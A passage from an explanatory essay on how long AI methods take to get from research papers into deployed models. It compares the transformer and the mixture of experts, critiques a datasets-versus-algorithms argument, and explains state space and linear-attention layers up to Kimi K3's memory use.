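# Lags between AI research ideas and deployed capabilities, and what they mean for forecasting

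## How the gap between a research idea and its use is dated

New methods in artificial intelligence usually appear first in a research paper and only later, if ever, in a product. To estimate when, or whether, a new method will matter in something people use, a forecaster can look at the history of earlier methods. Each has a publication date, and many have a date on which a developer first used them. But the lag for the same method can be two years or thirty-four, depending on which two events are used to measure it.

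Most of the methods discussed here concern large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. Each layer's parameters, which are adjustable values, determine how it transforms the numbers, and a large model has billions of them. During a training run, the developer has the model predict text repeatedly, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly after each error. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so nobody can try every published idea at full size. Inference means running the finished model to produce tokens for users, with its parameters fixed.

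Training and inference both depend on kernels, low-level programs that each run one operation efficiently on a particular kind of chip. A method that needs fewer calculations than its rival can still run slower because nobody has written a good kernel for it. Developers release the parameters of open-weight models, so anyone can load these models and inspect their design, but keep the parameters of closed models on their own servers and sell access.

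### Five milestones

Five events mark the way of a method from idea to general use:

1. Paper: researchers publish the work that today's versions of the method build on directly.
2. Proof at scale: someone trains a model of billions of parameters with the method and shows that it still works.
3. First release: a developer offers users a model that contains it, as a service or as a download.
4. Flagship use: a leading developer puts it into its main, most capable model line.
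5. Default use: most new flagship models whose design is public use it.

A lag is the time between two of these events. Proof at scale is a separate event because a gain in a small model may shrink or vanish in a large one, and testing this with a full-size training run is expensive. The events can happen in a different order or at the same time. For example, a company may publish the paper on its own method on the day of the release or a year later. A method may also never reach the later events.

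All five concern what researchers and developers do. Adoption by users comes later, after a separate delay. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that machine-assisted writing in consumer complaints surged within three to four months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In job postings by small organisations, the rise began after about five months. Those are quick responses to a free product that needs only a web browser. Scientists have moved more slowly. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) covers half a million papers and finds that scientists mostly adopt older, smaller models, and that most papers which discuss foundation models (large general-purpose models) do not deploy one. Firms add further delays. Two forecasters who agree on the facts can therefore give different years for the same capability if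 one dates it by first release and the other by widespread use.

### Why both ends need a name

Medical researchers have studied lags for decades, and their experience shows that matching estimates may measure different things. A common claim in that field is that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers and found three independent sources for the figure. Each had measured a different lag, so their agreement was a coincidence. The first covered the time from original research to implementation and reached 17 by adding up the results of other studies, one of which gave a range of 6 to 13 years. With that range carried through, the total becomes 17 to 23 years. The second traced papers on the care of newborns back through four generations of citations. The third covered the time from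 drug discovery to market, and 17 years was the top of a range that began at 10.

One study in the same review shows how much the choice of end point can change the measured lag. It traced highly cited medical advances back to the first description of each. The median time from first description to a highly cited publication was 24 years. The time from first description to first specific use ranged from 0 to 221 years across the middle half of cases.

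Even when both ends of a lag are defined, a change in its length can be hard to interpret. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measures the time from the release of the newest model family named in a medical study to the quarter in which the study appears. Across 5,775 records, the mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026, or from about four months to about eighteen. Part of that rise occurred because a model family with no new releases gets one quarter older every quarter, so the lag grows if researchers keep studying the same models. If the mix of model families had stayed as it was in 2023, the mean would have reached 10.92 quarters. Researchers did move to newer models, but not fast enough to keep the lag steady.

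### Datasets over algorithms

*Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross in the online magazine Edge, covers six much-publicised AI advances. For each, it gives how long before the advance the key algorithm had been published and how long before it the key dataset had become available.

| Year | Advance | Key algorithm | Age in years | Key dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
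| 1994 | Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue defeats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005 | Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from Google's web and news pages | 0 |
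| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins at *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and similar sites | 1 |
| 2014 | Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects at near-human level | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| 2015 | Google DeepMind's program reaches human parity on 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over fifty games | 2 |
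| Mean | | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The algorithm ages total 109 years, a mean of about 18, and the dataset ages total 16 years, a mean of under 3. Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets may have been the limiting factor. He hypothesised that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often lie unused in the literature until a large, good dataset becomes available, and engineers then tune them to current hardware. If he is right, forecasters should give more attention to new datasets and less to new papers. He also suggested that the algorithms and hardware for passing standardised exams, or even the Turing test, might already exist.

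In all six rows, the algorithm is at least seven years older than the dataset. However, these figures are not enough to support the conclusion.

To begin with, all six are successes, and famous ones. Algorithms of the 1980s that led nowhere have no row in the table, and neither do datasets that nobody did much with. So 18 years is the average wait among methods that arrived, picked by someone who already knew that they had. The reader of a new paper is in a different position, because she doesn't know whether her method will arrive at all. (Statisticians call a method that is still waiting right-censored: the record shows only that its lag exceeds its present age.)

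The two columns also follow different dating rules. In five of the six cases (Deep Blue is the exception), the essay calls the algorithm a "variant" of an older one and gives the older one's age. For Watson's documents, it uses the date of the latest update, one year before the contest, although Wikipedia had been online since 2001. By that rule, a collection updated annually is never more than a year old, however long it has existed, while a founding paper keeps ageing. Dating algorithms by their founding papers and data by its newest edition therefore makes the algorithms look old and the data young, whichever of them was holding up progress.

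GoogLeNet's lag depends heavily on which earlier work is taken as the starting point. *How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025), a study of labelled image datasets, traces the convolutional network, a design that scans an image for local patterns, back to 1980 and dates ImageNet to 2009. It describes AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, as the milestone that made deep learning the dominant approach. GoogLeNet's algorithm was 34 years old in 2014 if counted from 1980, but only two if counted from AlexNet, its nearest well-known predecessor. The second count makes the algorithm younger than its dataset, which was five years old, but lowers the mean algorithm age for the whole column only from 18 years to 14.

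Watson's row has a similar problem. Its algorithm, the mixture of experts, divides the work among specialised sub-networks, and the essay dates it to 1991. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also names a mixture-of-experts design, but cites no work on it from before 2017. The two starting dates are 26 years apart. Neither is wrong, but a forecaster estimating how long a new paper will take to reach use should start from the version that developers could have used, which for present-day language models is the 2017 one.

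The end point is also loosely defined. Deep Blue's match and Watson's quiz victory were public demonstrations, closer to proof at scale than to a release, so the essay's 18-year figure doesn't measure the wait between a paper and a product.

A lack of data may explain the delays between algorithms and their use, but so may a lack of computing power, since chips grew faster throughout all six delays and the essay has no column for them. Souza and colleagues give both a role. In their account, computers of the 1980s and 1990s could train neural networks only on toy problems, and large training sets were also scarce. Graphics chips eased the first constraint, and open labelled datasets then let researchers find out which network designs worked.

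CIFAR-10, the dataset at the centre of the study by Souza and colleagues, was useful despite its small size. It holds 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, while the full ImageNet has more than 14 million images. Students at a 2008 summer school did much of the labelling. Because CIFAR-10 was small enough for a laptop, researchers could test a design on it quickly and move to ImageNet if the design did well. Two of the scientists interviewed for the study, Yoshua Bengio and Rob Fergus, said that AlexNet was developed this way. Fergus doubted that the AlexNet paper would have happened without CIFAR-10, but he is not a neutral source because he helped build the dataset. The study also compares the citation records of 28,393 papers. Those that mention CIFAR-10 alone received about 52% more citations from patents than otherwise similar papers. Souza and colleagues call their evidence primarily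 descriptive, and we can't tell from citation counts whether AlexNet would have come later, or not at all, with some other small dataset.

If their account is roughly right, CIFAR-10 mattered because it helped people improve the algorithms, so datasets and algorithms are not competing explanations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, provides further support in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. It analysed about a hundred computer vision models on ImageNet and divided the gains among algorithms, computing power and data. It estimated that the contribution from better algorithms was equivalent to doubling computing power every nine months. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the algorithm was already finished in 1989. Researchers also tend to build a dataset for a problem when they think the problem is coming within reach, so in some cases the prospect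 of success may have prompted the dataset, which would make a short wait between the two unsurprising.

### What closed developers do not disclose

Better dating rules can fix much of this, but they can't supply missing observations. Dating an idea's use in flagship models requires knowing what is inside them, and the companies that make the best-known ones mostly don't disclose this. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture. The models assessed included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

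*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score across all indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of that fall comes from stricter indicators and a changed list of companies, so it overstates how much more secretive companies became. But some companies did withdraw. Only 30% of those the index team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

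Partial disclosure helps only a little. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind confirms that the model is a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a mixture of experts. It credits "developments to the model architecture" with part of the improvement over earlier models but names none of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) adds nothing on this point and refers readers to the earlier card. Much more is public about Gemma 4, an open-weight family from the same company. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists 25.2 billion parameters for one of its models, with about 3.8 billion used for any one token. The model has 30 layers, 25 of which look only at a limited window of text while five can look at all of it. Each layer has a pool of 128 experts, and every token goes to eight of them and to one more that all tokens share. A historian can date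 the use of all these methods in Gemma, but very little besides the mixture of experts in Gemini.

Flagship and default use are visible mainly in open-weight models, which biases the recorded dates late. A closed developer may already have been using a method when it first appears in an open-weight flagship, so the recorded date is the latest that the true one can be. The start of the lag can also be dated too late. Souza and colleagues observe that the field has moved away from sharing data and methods, and a company that keeps an idea to itself leaves no paper to count from. If a university team later publishes the same idea, the record will show a delay between paper and use, even though the method was in use before the paper existed.

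## The transformer and the mixture of experts: two Google papers of 2017

In January 2017, a team at Google published the sparsely gated mixture of experts (MoE), a way to give a language model many more parameters with little extra computation per token. In June, another Google team published the transformer. Noam Shazeer was an author of both papers. The largest open-weight models of 2026 combine the two methods, but developers adopted them at very different speeds. Three years after the transformer paper, OpenAI was selling access to a transformer as its most capable model. MoE took about seven years to reach a leading developer's main line of models, as far as the public record shows, although the 2017 paper described MoE models of up to 137 billion parameters. The two papers share a company, a year and an author, so none of these can explain the difference.

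### How attention works

Until 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a list of numbers called the hidden state. It needs the hidden state after the ninety-ninth token to compute the one after the hundredth. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this makes training hard to run in parallel, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors a developer has. The most common kind of recurrent network was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which has adjustable gates that control what stays in the hidden state.

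Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the hidden state. They kept attention, a mechanism that earlier translation models had used alongside recurrence, and built the whole network around it. An attention layer computes three new lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It then combines them by this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

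Q, K and V are tables with one row per token. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of tokens, which is high where the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key, stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output of softmax attention for that token is the average of all the values, using these weights. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight copies of softmax attention in parallel in every layer, with different parameters, so that a token could draw on several kinds of relation at once. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token's list separately.

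The formula does not use the result for an earlier token to compute the result for a later one. During training, the whole passage is already available, so the chip can compute the scores for all pairs together, and the model can predict every next token in one pass. A mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the model cannot copy the answer from the text ahead. An attention layer needs a fixed number of sequential steps whatever the length of the passage, while a recurrent layer needs n steps for n tokens.

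However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that an attention layer takes about n² × d operations and a recurrent layer about n × d², where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of each token's list. Attention therefore takes fewer operations when n is smaller than d. Their d was 512, so attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a sentence of 50 tokens, but would take almost 200 times as many for a document of 100,000. This growth hardly mattered for their work because they were translating sentences.

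A transformer still has to generate text sequentially, producing one token, adding it to the text and running again for the next. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change between runs, so the system stores them instead of recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs, lists IBM's Granite 4.1, a 30-billion-parameter model, with 64 layers and eight sets of keys and values per layer. Each key and each value holds 128 two-byte numbers, so the cache takes 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes, or 256 kibibytes, per token. A single conversation at the model's full length of 131,072 tokens fills 32 gibibytes, while the parameters need about 60 gigabytes at the same precision.

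### From translation to ChatGPT

The transformer's first results were in machine translation, where it did well at small scale. On a standard English-to-German test, the larger version scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, had scored 26.4, and the MoE model from January had scored 26.0. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 after twelve hours of training on one machine with eight graphics chips, using about a sixth of the computation the MoE model had needed. The MoE model had 8.7 billion parameters, about forty times as many as the larger transformer. Any university group with one good machine could check the transformer result, which probably helped it spread.

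In October 2018, Google researchers published BERT, a transformer that learned from ordinary text by filling in hidden words and could then be adapted to many tasks with a little more training. Google put BERT's parameters online the next month, a lag of 17 months from the transformer paper by the definition of first release used here. In October 2019, Google announced that BERT was helping to rank results in Google Search, at first for about one in ten English queries in the United States.

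The transformer reached proof at scale in the same month as the Search announcement, when Google researchers trained T5, a transformer with 11 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, is an earlier candidate from February 2019. OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 and began to offer access to it in June. June 2020 is the clearest date for flagship use, because before then the leading developers mostly treated their best language models as research and had no product line to put them in. No single event marks default use, but by 2020 nearly all the leading language models with a public design were transformers.

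ChatGPT followed in November 2022, five years and five months after the paper. That interval measures the lag to adoption by users, since most people first encountered a transformer through ChatGPT. The transformer had already been the standard design for more than two years. ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 mainly in having further training, including training on people's ratings of answers, and a free chat page. A forecaster who waited for ChatGPT as a sign that transformers worked would have been years late.

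### How a mixture of experts works

The mixture of experts (MoE) began in 1991 with "Adaptive mixtures of local experts", by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton (cited in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, 2022). In most of the work that followed, the mixture was the entire model, and a simple gate gave every expert some weight, so every expert had to run. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues made the mixture a layer inside a larger network, with up to thousands of experts, and ran only a few of them for each token.

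For a token with the list of numbers x, the layer's output is

y = G₁(x)·E₁(x) + G₂(x)·E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)·Eₙ(x)

Each E is an expert, a small feed-forward network, and each G is the weight the router gives that expert. The router computes a score for every expert, keeps the k highest, and applies softmax to those. All other weights are exactly zero, so the chip can skip those experts. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The router keeps the 2 and the 1, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The output is 0.73 times the first expert's result plus 0.27 times the second's.

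A mixture-of-experts model has more total parameters than active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a given token. In a dense model, the two counts are equal. A model with 200 million parameters in attention and other shared parts, plus eight experts of 100 million each, has 200 + 8 × 100 = 1,000 million total parameters. If each token goes to two experts, the model has 200 + 2 × 100 = 400 million active parameters. It needs as much memory as a dense model with one billion parameters, but only about as much computation as one with 400 million.

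Shazeer and colleagues tried this on a very large scale for the time. On a standard collection of about 829 million words of news, the fastest of their models with over four billion parameters beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, using 6% of the computation. On 100 billion words from Google's news archive, a model with 65,536 experts and 68 billion parameters had 39% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than an LSTM model with similar computation. Doubling the number of experts made the result worse. Adding experts helped more on the larger collection than on the smaller one, where the gains shrank above a billion parameters. Part of the delay was therefore probably a wait for enough text, which fits the argument about datasets in the previous section.

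So by the five milestones, MoE had its proof at scale in the founding paper, with no lag. But the experts in these models sat between LSTM layers, and five months later the transformer beat the best LSTM translators. Researchers still had to show that experts also worked inside a transformer. Google's *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) did so in June 2020. It trained a transformer with experts and more than 600 billion parameters to translate 100 languages into English, in four days on 2,048 of Google's own chips. Shazeer was again an author.

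### What held experts back

Shazeer and colleagues found that the router tends to keep choosing the same few experts, because experts that receive more tokens learn faster and are then chosen even more often. To prevent this, they added a penalty to the training error. For each batch, they summed the weights that each expert received, divided the standard deviation of these sums by their mean, and squared the result. A second penalty evened out the number of tokens per expert. In a test with 256 experts and no penalty, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8. With small amounts of both penalties, the busiest expert carried 1.14 times the average load, and perplexity was 35.6.

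Even when the router balances the load, a mixture of experts uses chips less efficiently. Graphics chips are efficient when they apply the same parameters to many tokens at once. If each of 1,024 tokens goes to four of 256 experts, each expert gets only about 16 tokens. The experts are also on different chips, so the system has to send each token's numbers over the network and bring the results back. Shazeer and colleagues noted that a graphics chip's computing capacity may be thousands of times its network capacity. They pooled tokens from many chips into larger batches and made each expert bigger, so that it did more computation per number sent. Even so, their low-computation models with many experts ran at 0.74 to 0.90 trillion operations per second on each chip, against 1.07 to 1.29 trillion for models without experts. GShard automated the distribution of work across chips. A developer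 adds short notes to the model's code, and the compiler splits the work.

Training could also become unstable. William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer, who published the Switch Transformer in January 2021, listed instability, complexity and communication as obstacles to wider use. A router sends each token only to the experts with the highest scores, so a small rounding error in a score can send the token to a different expert. Fedus and his colleagues ran the router's arithmetic at higher precision, started training from smaller parameter values and sent each token to just one expert. With these changes they trained models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

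That was nearly three years before a widely used language model was built with experts. Serving cost is the most likely reason for much of the remaining delay. MoE saves computation but not memory, because any token might need any expert. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active. At one byte per parameter, it needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one. A service with thousands of simultaneous users can share the nine chips among them and keep most experts in use. A laboratory with a few users still has to pay for nearly all of the memory, but saves little on computation. Few developers had a language model with many users in 2021, so the saving per token was probably worth less to them than it became after ChatGPT.

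In the meantime, dense models remained the safe choice. GPT-3 was dense, as were Google's PaLM in 2022 and all of Meta's Llama models up to the 405-billion-parameter version of July 2024. In December 2023, the French company Mistral released Mixtral, an MoE model with eight experts per layer. It activates two of them for each token, and so uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters. Google announced in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro used MoE. DeepSeek-V3 followed in December 2024, and Meta switched to MoE with Llama 4 in April 2025. In July 2025, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) described MoE in *Towards Greater Leverage* as "a dominant architecture" for scaling language models.

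The mixture of experts has become more dominant since. Raschka lists 70 models from late April to late November 2026, and 54 of them use experts. These include all 42 models with more than 33 billion total parameters, among them flagships from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and Tencent. Some entries are variants of others, so the counts overstate the number of independent decisions. The share of parameters used for each token has also shrunk. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, or 3.7%, compared with more than a quarter in Mixtral.

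| Milestone | Transformer | Lag from paper | Mixture of experts | Lag from paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | June 2017 | | January 2017 | |
| Proof at scale | October 2019 (T5) | 2 years 4 months | January 2017 with LSTM layers; June 2020 in a transformer (GShard) | None; 3 years 5 months |
| First release | November 2018 (BERT) | 1 year 5 months | December 2023 (Mixtral) | 6 years 11 months |
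| Flagship use | June 2020 (GPT-3) | 3 years | February 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 7 years 1 month |
| Default use | 2020 | About 3 years | 2025 | About 8 years |

Two of the MoE dates could be earlier. Meta put a translation model with experts online in July 2022, so the lag to first release falls to five and a half years if specialised models count. Unconfirmed reports in 2023 also described OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, as a mixture of experts. If they were right, flagship use began about eleven months earlier. With either change, MoE's lag is still much longer than the transformer's, and a forecast that assumed 24 months from paper to use for every method would have put MoE's arrival at least three years too early.

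### Gains that grow with scale

Developers weigh a new method's benefit against its costs, and the benefit can change as training runs get larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence on this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that language model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find which inventions had produced the gain. They measured each invention's compute-equivalent gain, which is 3 if the old method needs 30 units of computation to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 10.

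They began with ablations, which remove one part of a model and measure how much worse it gets. In a small transformer, they varied the activation function, positional encoding, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and optimizer. Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for moving from an LSTM to a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At this size, the changes left nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

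So they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Loss is the prediction error, 1.9 is the part that no model can remove, and C is the computation spent on training. The exponent α measures how fast the error falls as C rises. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, almost the same (0.089) for a transformer without the post-2017 improvements, and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the curves for the modern transformer and the LSTM have different slopes, the transformer's advantage grows with computation. It grows roughly as C to the power of 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so every tenfold increase in computation nearly doubles it. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain at an easy loss target and a 29-fold gain at a harder one. By extending the curves, they estimated a gain of about 77-fold for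 the training budgets of 2017.

For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the reconstructed total gain is 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divide a budget between a bigger model and more data contributes another 3.7. Both gains depend on scale. The improvements with a constant gain together contribute a factor of 2.6. Because the factors multiply, it is fair to split the credit by their logarithms, which attributes 88% to the two scale-dependent changes.

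These large figures are extrapolated from very small models, and they are fragile. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total of 3,360 could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves pinned to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. Developers have also spent years learning how to tune large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. On the other hand, the figures understate the transformer's advantage because they count operations rather than hours, and the transformer was attractive in the first place because a chip can do its operations in parallel.

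Other work supports the pattern itself. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* also suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few scale-dependent changes and from better data. An experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compared public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Using 10¹⁹ operations, newer data brought a gain of 12.0 and newer model recipes one of 3.7. The figure for recipes excludes the largest step, the move to the transformer, because the 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The essay also warns that its models are too small to show many of the gains, and it argues that changes such as MoE were valuable mainly because they made it possible to use more computation.

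The gain from MoE probably grows with scale, although Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant of about 2, taken from other studies. Tian and colleagues, who work on Ant Group's Ling models, trained more than 300 models with and without experts and found that the advantage of experts grows with the training budget. Their formula predicts a gain of more than 7 at 10²² operations. To check it, they trained a model with 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares this result with another study's estimate of a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ operations. The two results are far apart, but in both the gain rises with computation.

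This may help explain the timing of MoE. The difficulty of running experts did not grow as fast as training budgets, so a saving too small to justify the effort in 2018 could have justified it by 2023. But the estimate of 20 counts against this explanation. If it is right, the saving was already large at budgets developers had reached by about 2020, and serving cost must account for more of the delay.

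A small early test can therefore understate a new method's later value. On the fitted curves, a transformer is about seven times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁶ operations and more than 300 times as efficient at 10²². If the curves are extended downwards, they cross at around 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would be more efficient. The exact crossing point means little because it is far outside the range of the experiments, but Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods lose in small tests and would win in large ones. Finding such methods would require paying for large tests.

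Misleading small tests didn't delay either of the 2017 methods, however. The transformer won its first small test, and MoE had large ones from the beginning. But the early results didn't show how large the benefit would eventually be. The transformer paper reported a gain of about two BLEU points and a training run that took less compute. A weak small-scale result isn't a reason for optimism either. Most of the changes in the ablations had a small gain that stayed about the same at every size tested, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small models and hurt large ones. Distinguishing these cases requires results at three or four sizes, which show whether the gap between the old and new methods is widening, provided the researchers tuned both equally carefully.

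## State space models: from a 2021 paper to the largest open models

Recurrence, which the transformer displaced in 2017, has since come back in a form that chips can train in parallel. State space models (SSMs) and their close relatives carry a fixed-size state from token to token, as the LSTM did, so their memory use does not grow with the length of the text. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Of its 93 layers, 69 carry a fixed-size state. K3 came almost five years after the 2021 paper that began the work on SSMs for long sequences, but less than nine months after the paper on the exact kind of layer it uses. A forecaster choosing between these two lags has to decide how much a method can change and still count as the same method.

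### The recurrence and how chips train it

A state space model handles each step of a sequence with two equations:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. A determines how much of the old state survives, B how the new input enters, and C how the layer reads the state. An LSTM bends the state through a non-linear function at every step, and an SSM doesn't. Because of this restriction, one can substitute the first equation into itself repeatedly:

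yₜ = CB xₜ + CAB xₜ₋₁ + CA²B xₜ₋₂ + …

The weight on each earlier input depends only on how far back it is, so a program can compute the weights once and apply them to every position at the same time. This operation is called a convolution.

For a sequence of 16,000 steps, the last weights involve A multiplied by itself thousands of times. With most choices of A, the result vanishes or explodes, and it is slow to compute either way. In October 2021, Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré of Stanford University published S4, which dealt with both problems. They took A from earlier work on matrices that make the state a running approximation of the whole input history. They then rewrote it as a diagonal matrix plus a simple correction, so that the weights were fast to compute. S4 was the first model to beat chance on a test of identifying whether a path connects two dots in an image, presented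 as a sequence of 16,384 pixels. It still trailed the transformer on language.

One likely reason is that S4 used the same A, B and C for every token, so a filler word entered the state as readily as a name. Gu and Tri Dao changed this in Mamba, published in December 2023. Mamba computes B, C and a step size from the current token (Bae, Acun and colleagues, *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, 2025). A large step erases most of the old state and writes the new token strongly, while a step near zero leaves the state almost unchanged.

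The weights then no longer depend on distance alone, so the convolution doesn't work, and Mamba uses a parallel scan instead. If one update turns h into A₁h + b₁ and the next turns h into A₂h + b₂, applying both turns h into A₂A₁h + (A₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form. A chip can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, covering n tokens in roughly log₂ n rounds. Gu and Dao reported that their largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched transformers twice its size.

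Mamba-2 followed in May 2024. It reduces A to a single number a in each head (one of the parallel copies of the mechanism within a layer). With C renamed as the query q, B as the key k and x as the value v, its output is

yₜ = sum over all s ≤ t of (aₛ₊₁ × … × aₜ)(qₜ · kₛ) vₛ

This is the attention formula without the softmax and with a decay that gives older tokens less weight. It lets chips do most of the computation as large matrix multiplications, which they perform very fast. According to *Mamba-3 Part 1*, an article on the next version, this made training two to eight times faster than with the original Mamba, and most developers of SSMs switched.

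### Forgetting and rewriting

Other researchers reached nearly the same formula from the transformer. In June 2020, Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues published linear attention, which drops the softmax. Without it, a layer doesn't need to store every key and value separately. It can add them into one table S:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The first line writes the value v in the direction of the key k, and the second reads whatever lies in the direction of the query q. Nothing is ever erased from the table. In an example from SGLang's *Kimi K3*, an explanation by the makers of a program for running language models, one key receives the value 1 and later the value 4, so a read returns 5. Similarly, if a text says that a man lives in Beijing and later that he has moved to Shanghai, the table returns a blend of the two cities.

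DeltaNet, from 2021, fixes this with the delta rule. The layer first reads the value the table holds for the current key. It then writes only the difference between the new value and the old one, multiplied by a strength β between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. For a key of length one, the next read returns (1 − β) times the old value plus β times the new one. In the example, β = 1 gives 4 and β = 0.5 gives 2.5.

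The delta rule changes only the entries that match a new key, so other old entries stay in the table. Gated DeltaNet, published in December 2024, therefore multiplies the whole table by a decay factor α before each write, as Mamba-2 does. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the old value of 1 shrinks to 0.9 and the next read returns 0.45 + 2 = 2.45.

Moonshot's researchers refined the decay in October 2025. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which has a separate decay factor for each of the 128 entries, or channels, of the key:

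Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Diag(αₜ) shrinks each row of the table at its own rate. The bracket then removes a share β of what remains under the current key, and the last term writes the new value. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet when all entries of α are equal. It also notes that β is still a single number, so KDA controls forgetting more finely than rewriting.

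### What the fixed state saves and what it loses

K3 has 96 heads in each KDA layer, and each head keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers. According to SGLang, when eight chips split the work, the state of all 69 KDA layers takes about 54 megabytes per conversation on each chip, whatever the conversation's length. The other 24 layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of softmax attention that stores keys and values in compressed form. This KV cache takes about 27 kilobytes per token on each chip, or 1.125 kilobytes per layer.

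| Tokens in the conversation | KDA state | MLA cache in K3 | K3 total | Total if all 93 layers used MLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54 MB | 27 MB | 81 MB | 105 MB |
| 100,000 | 54 MB | 2.7 GB | 2.8 GB | 10.5 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 54 MB | 27 GB | 27 GB | 105 GB |

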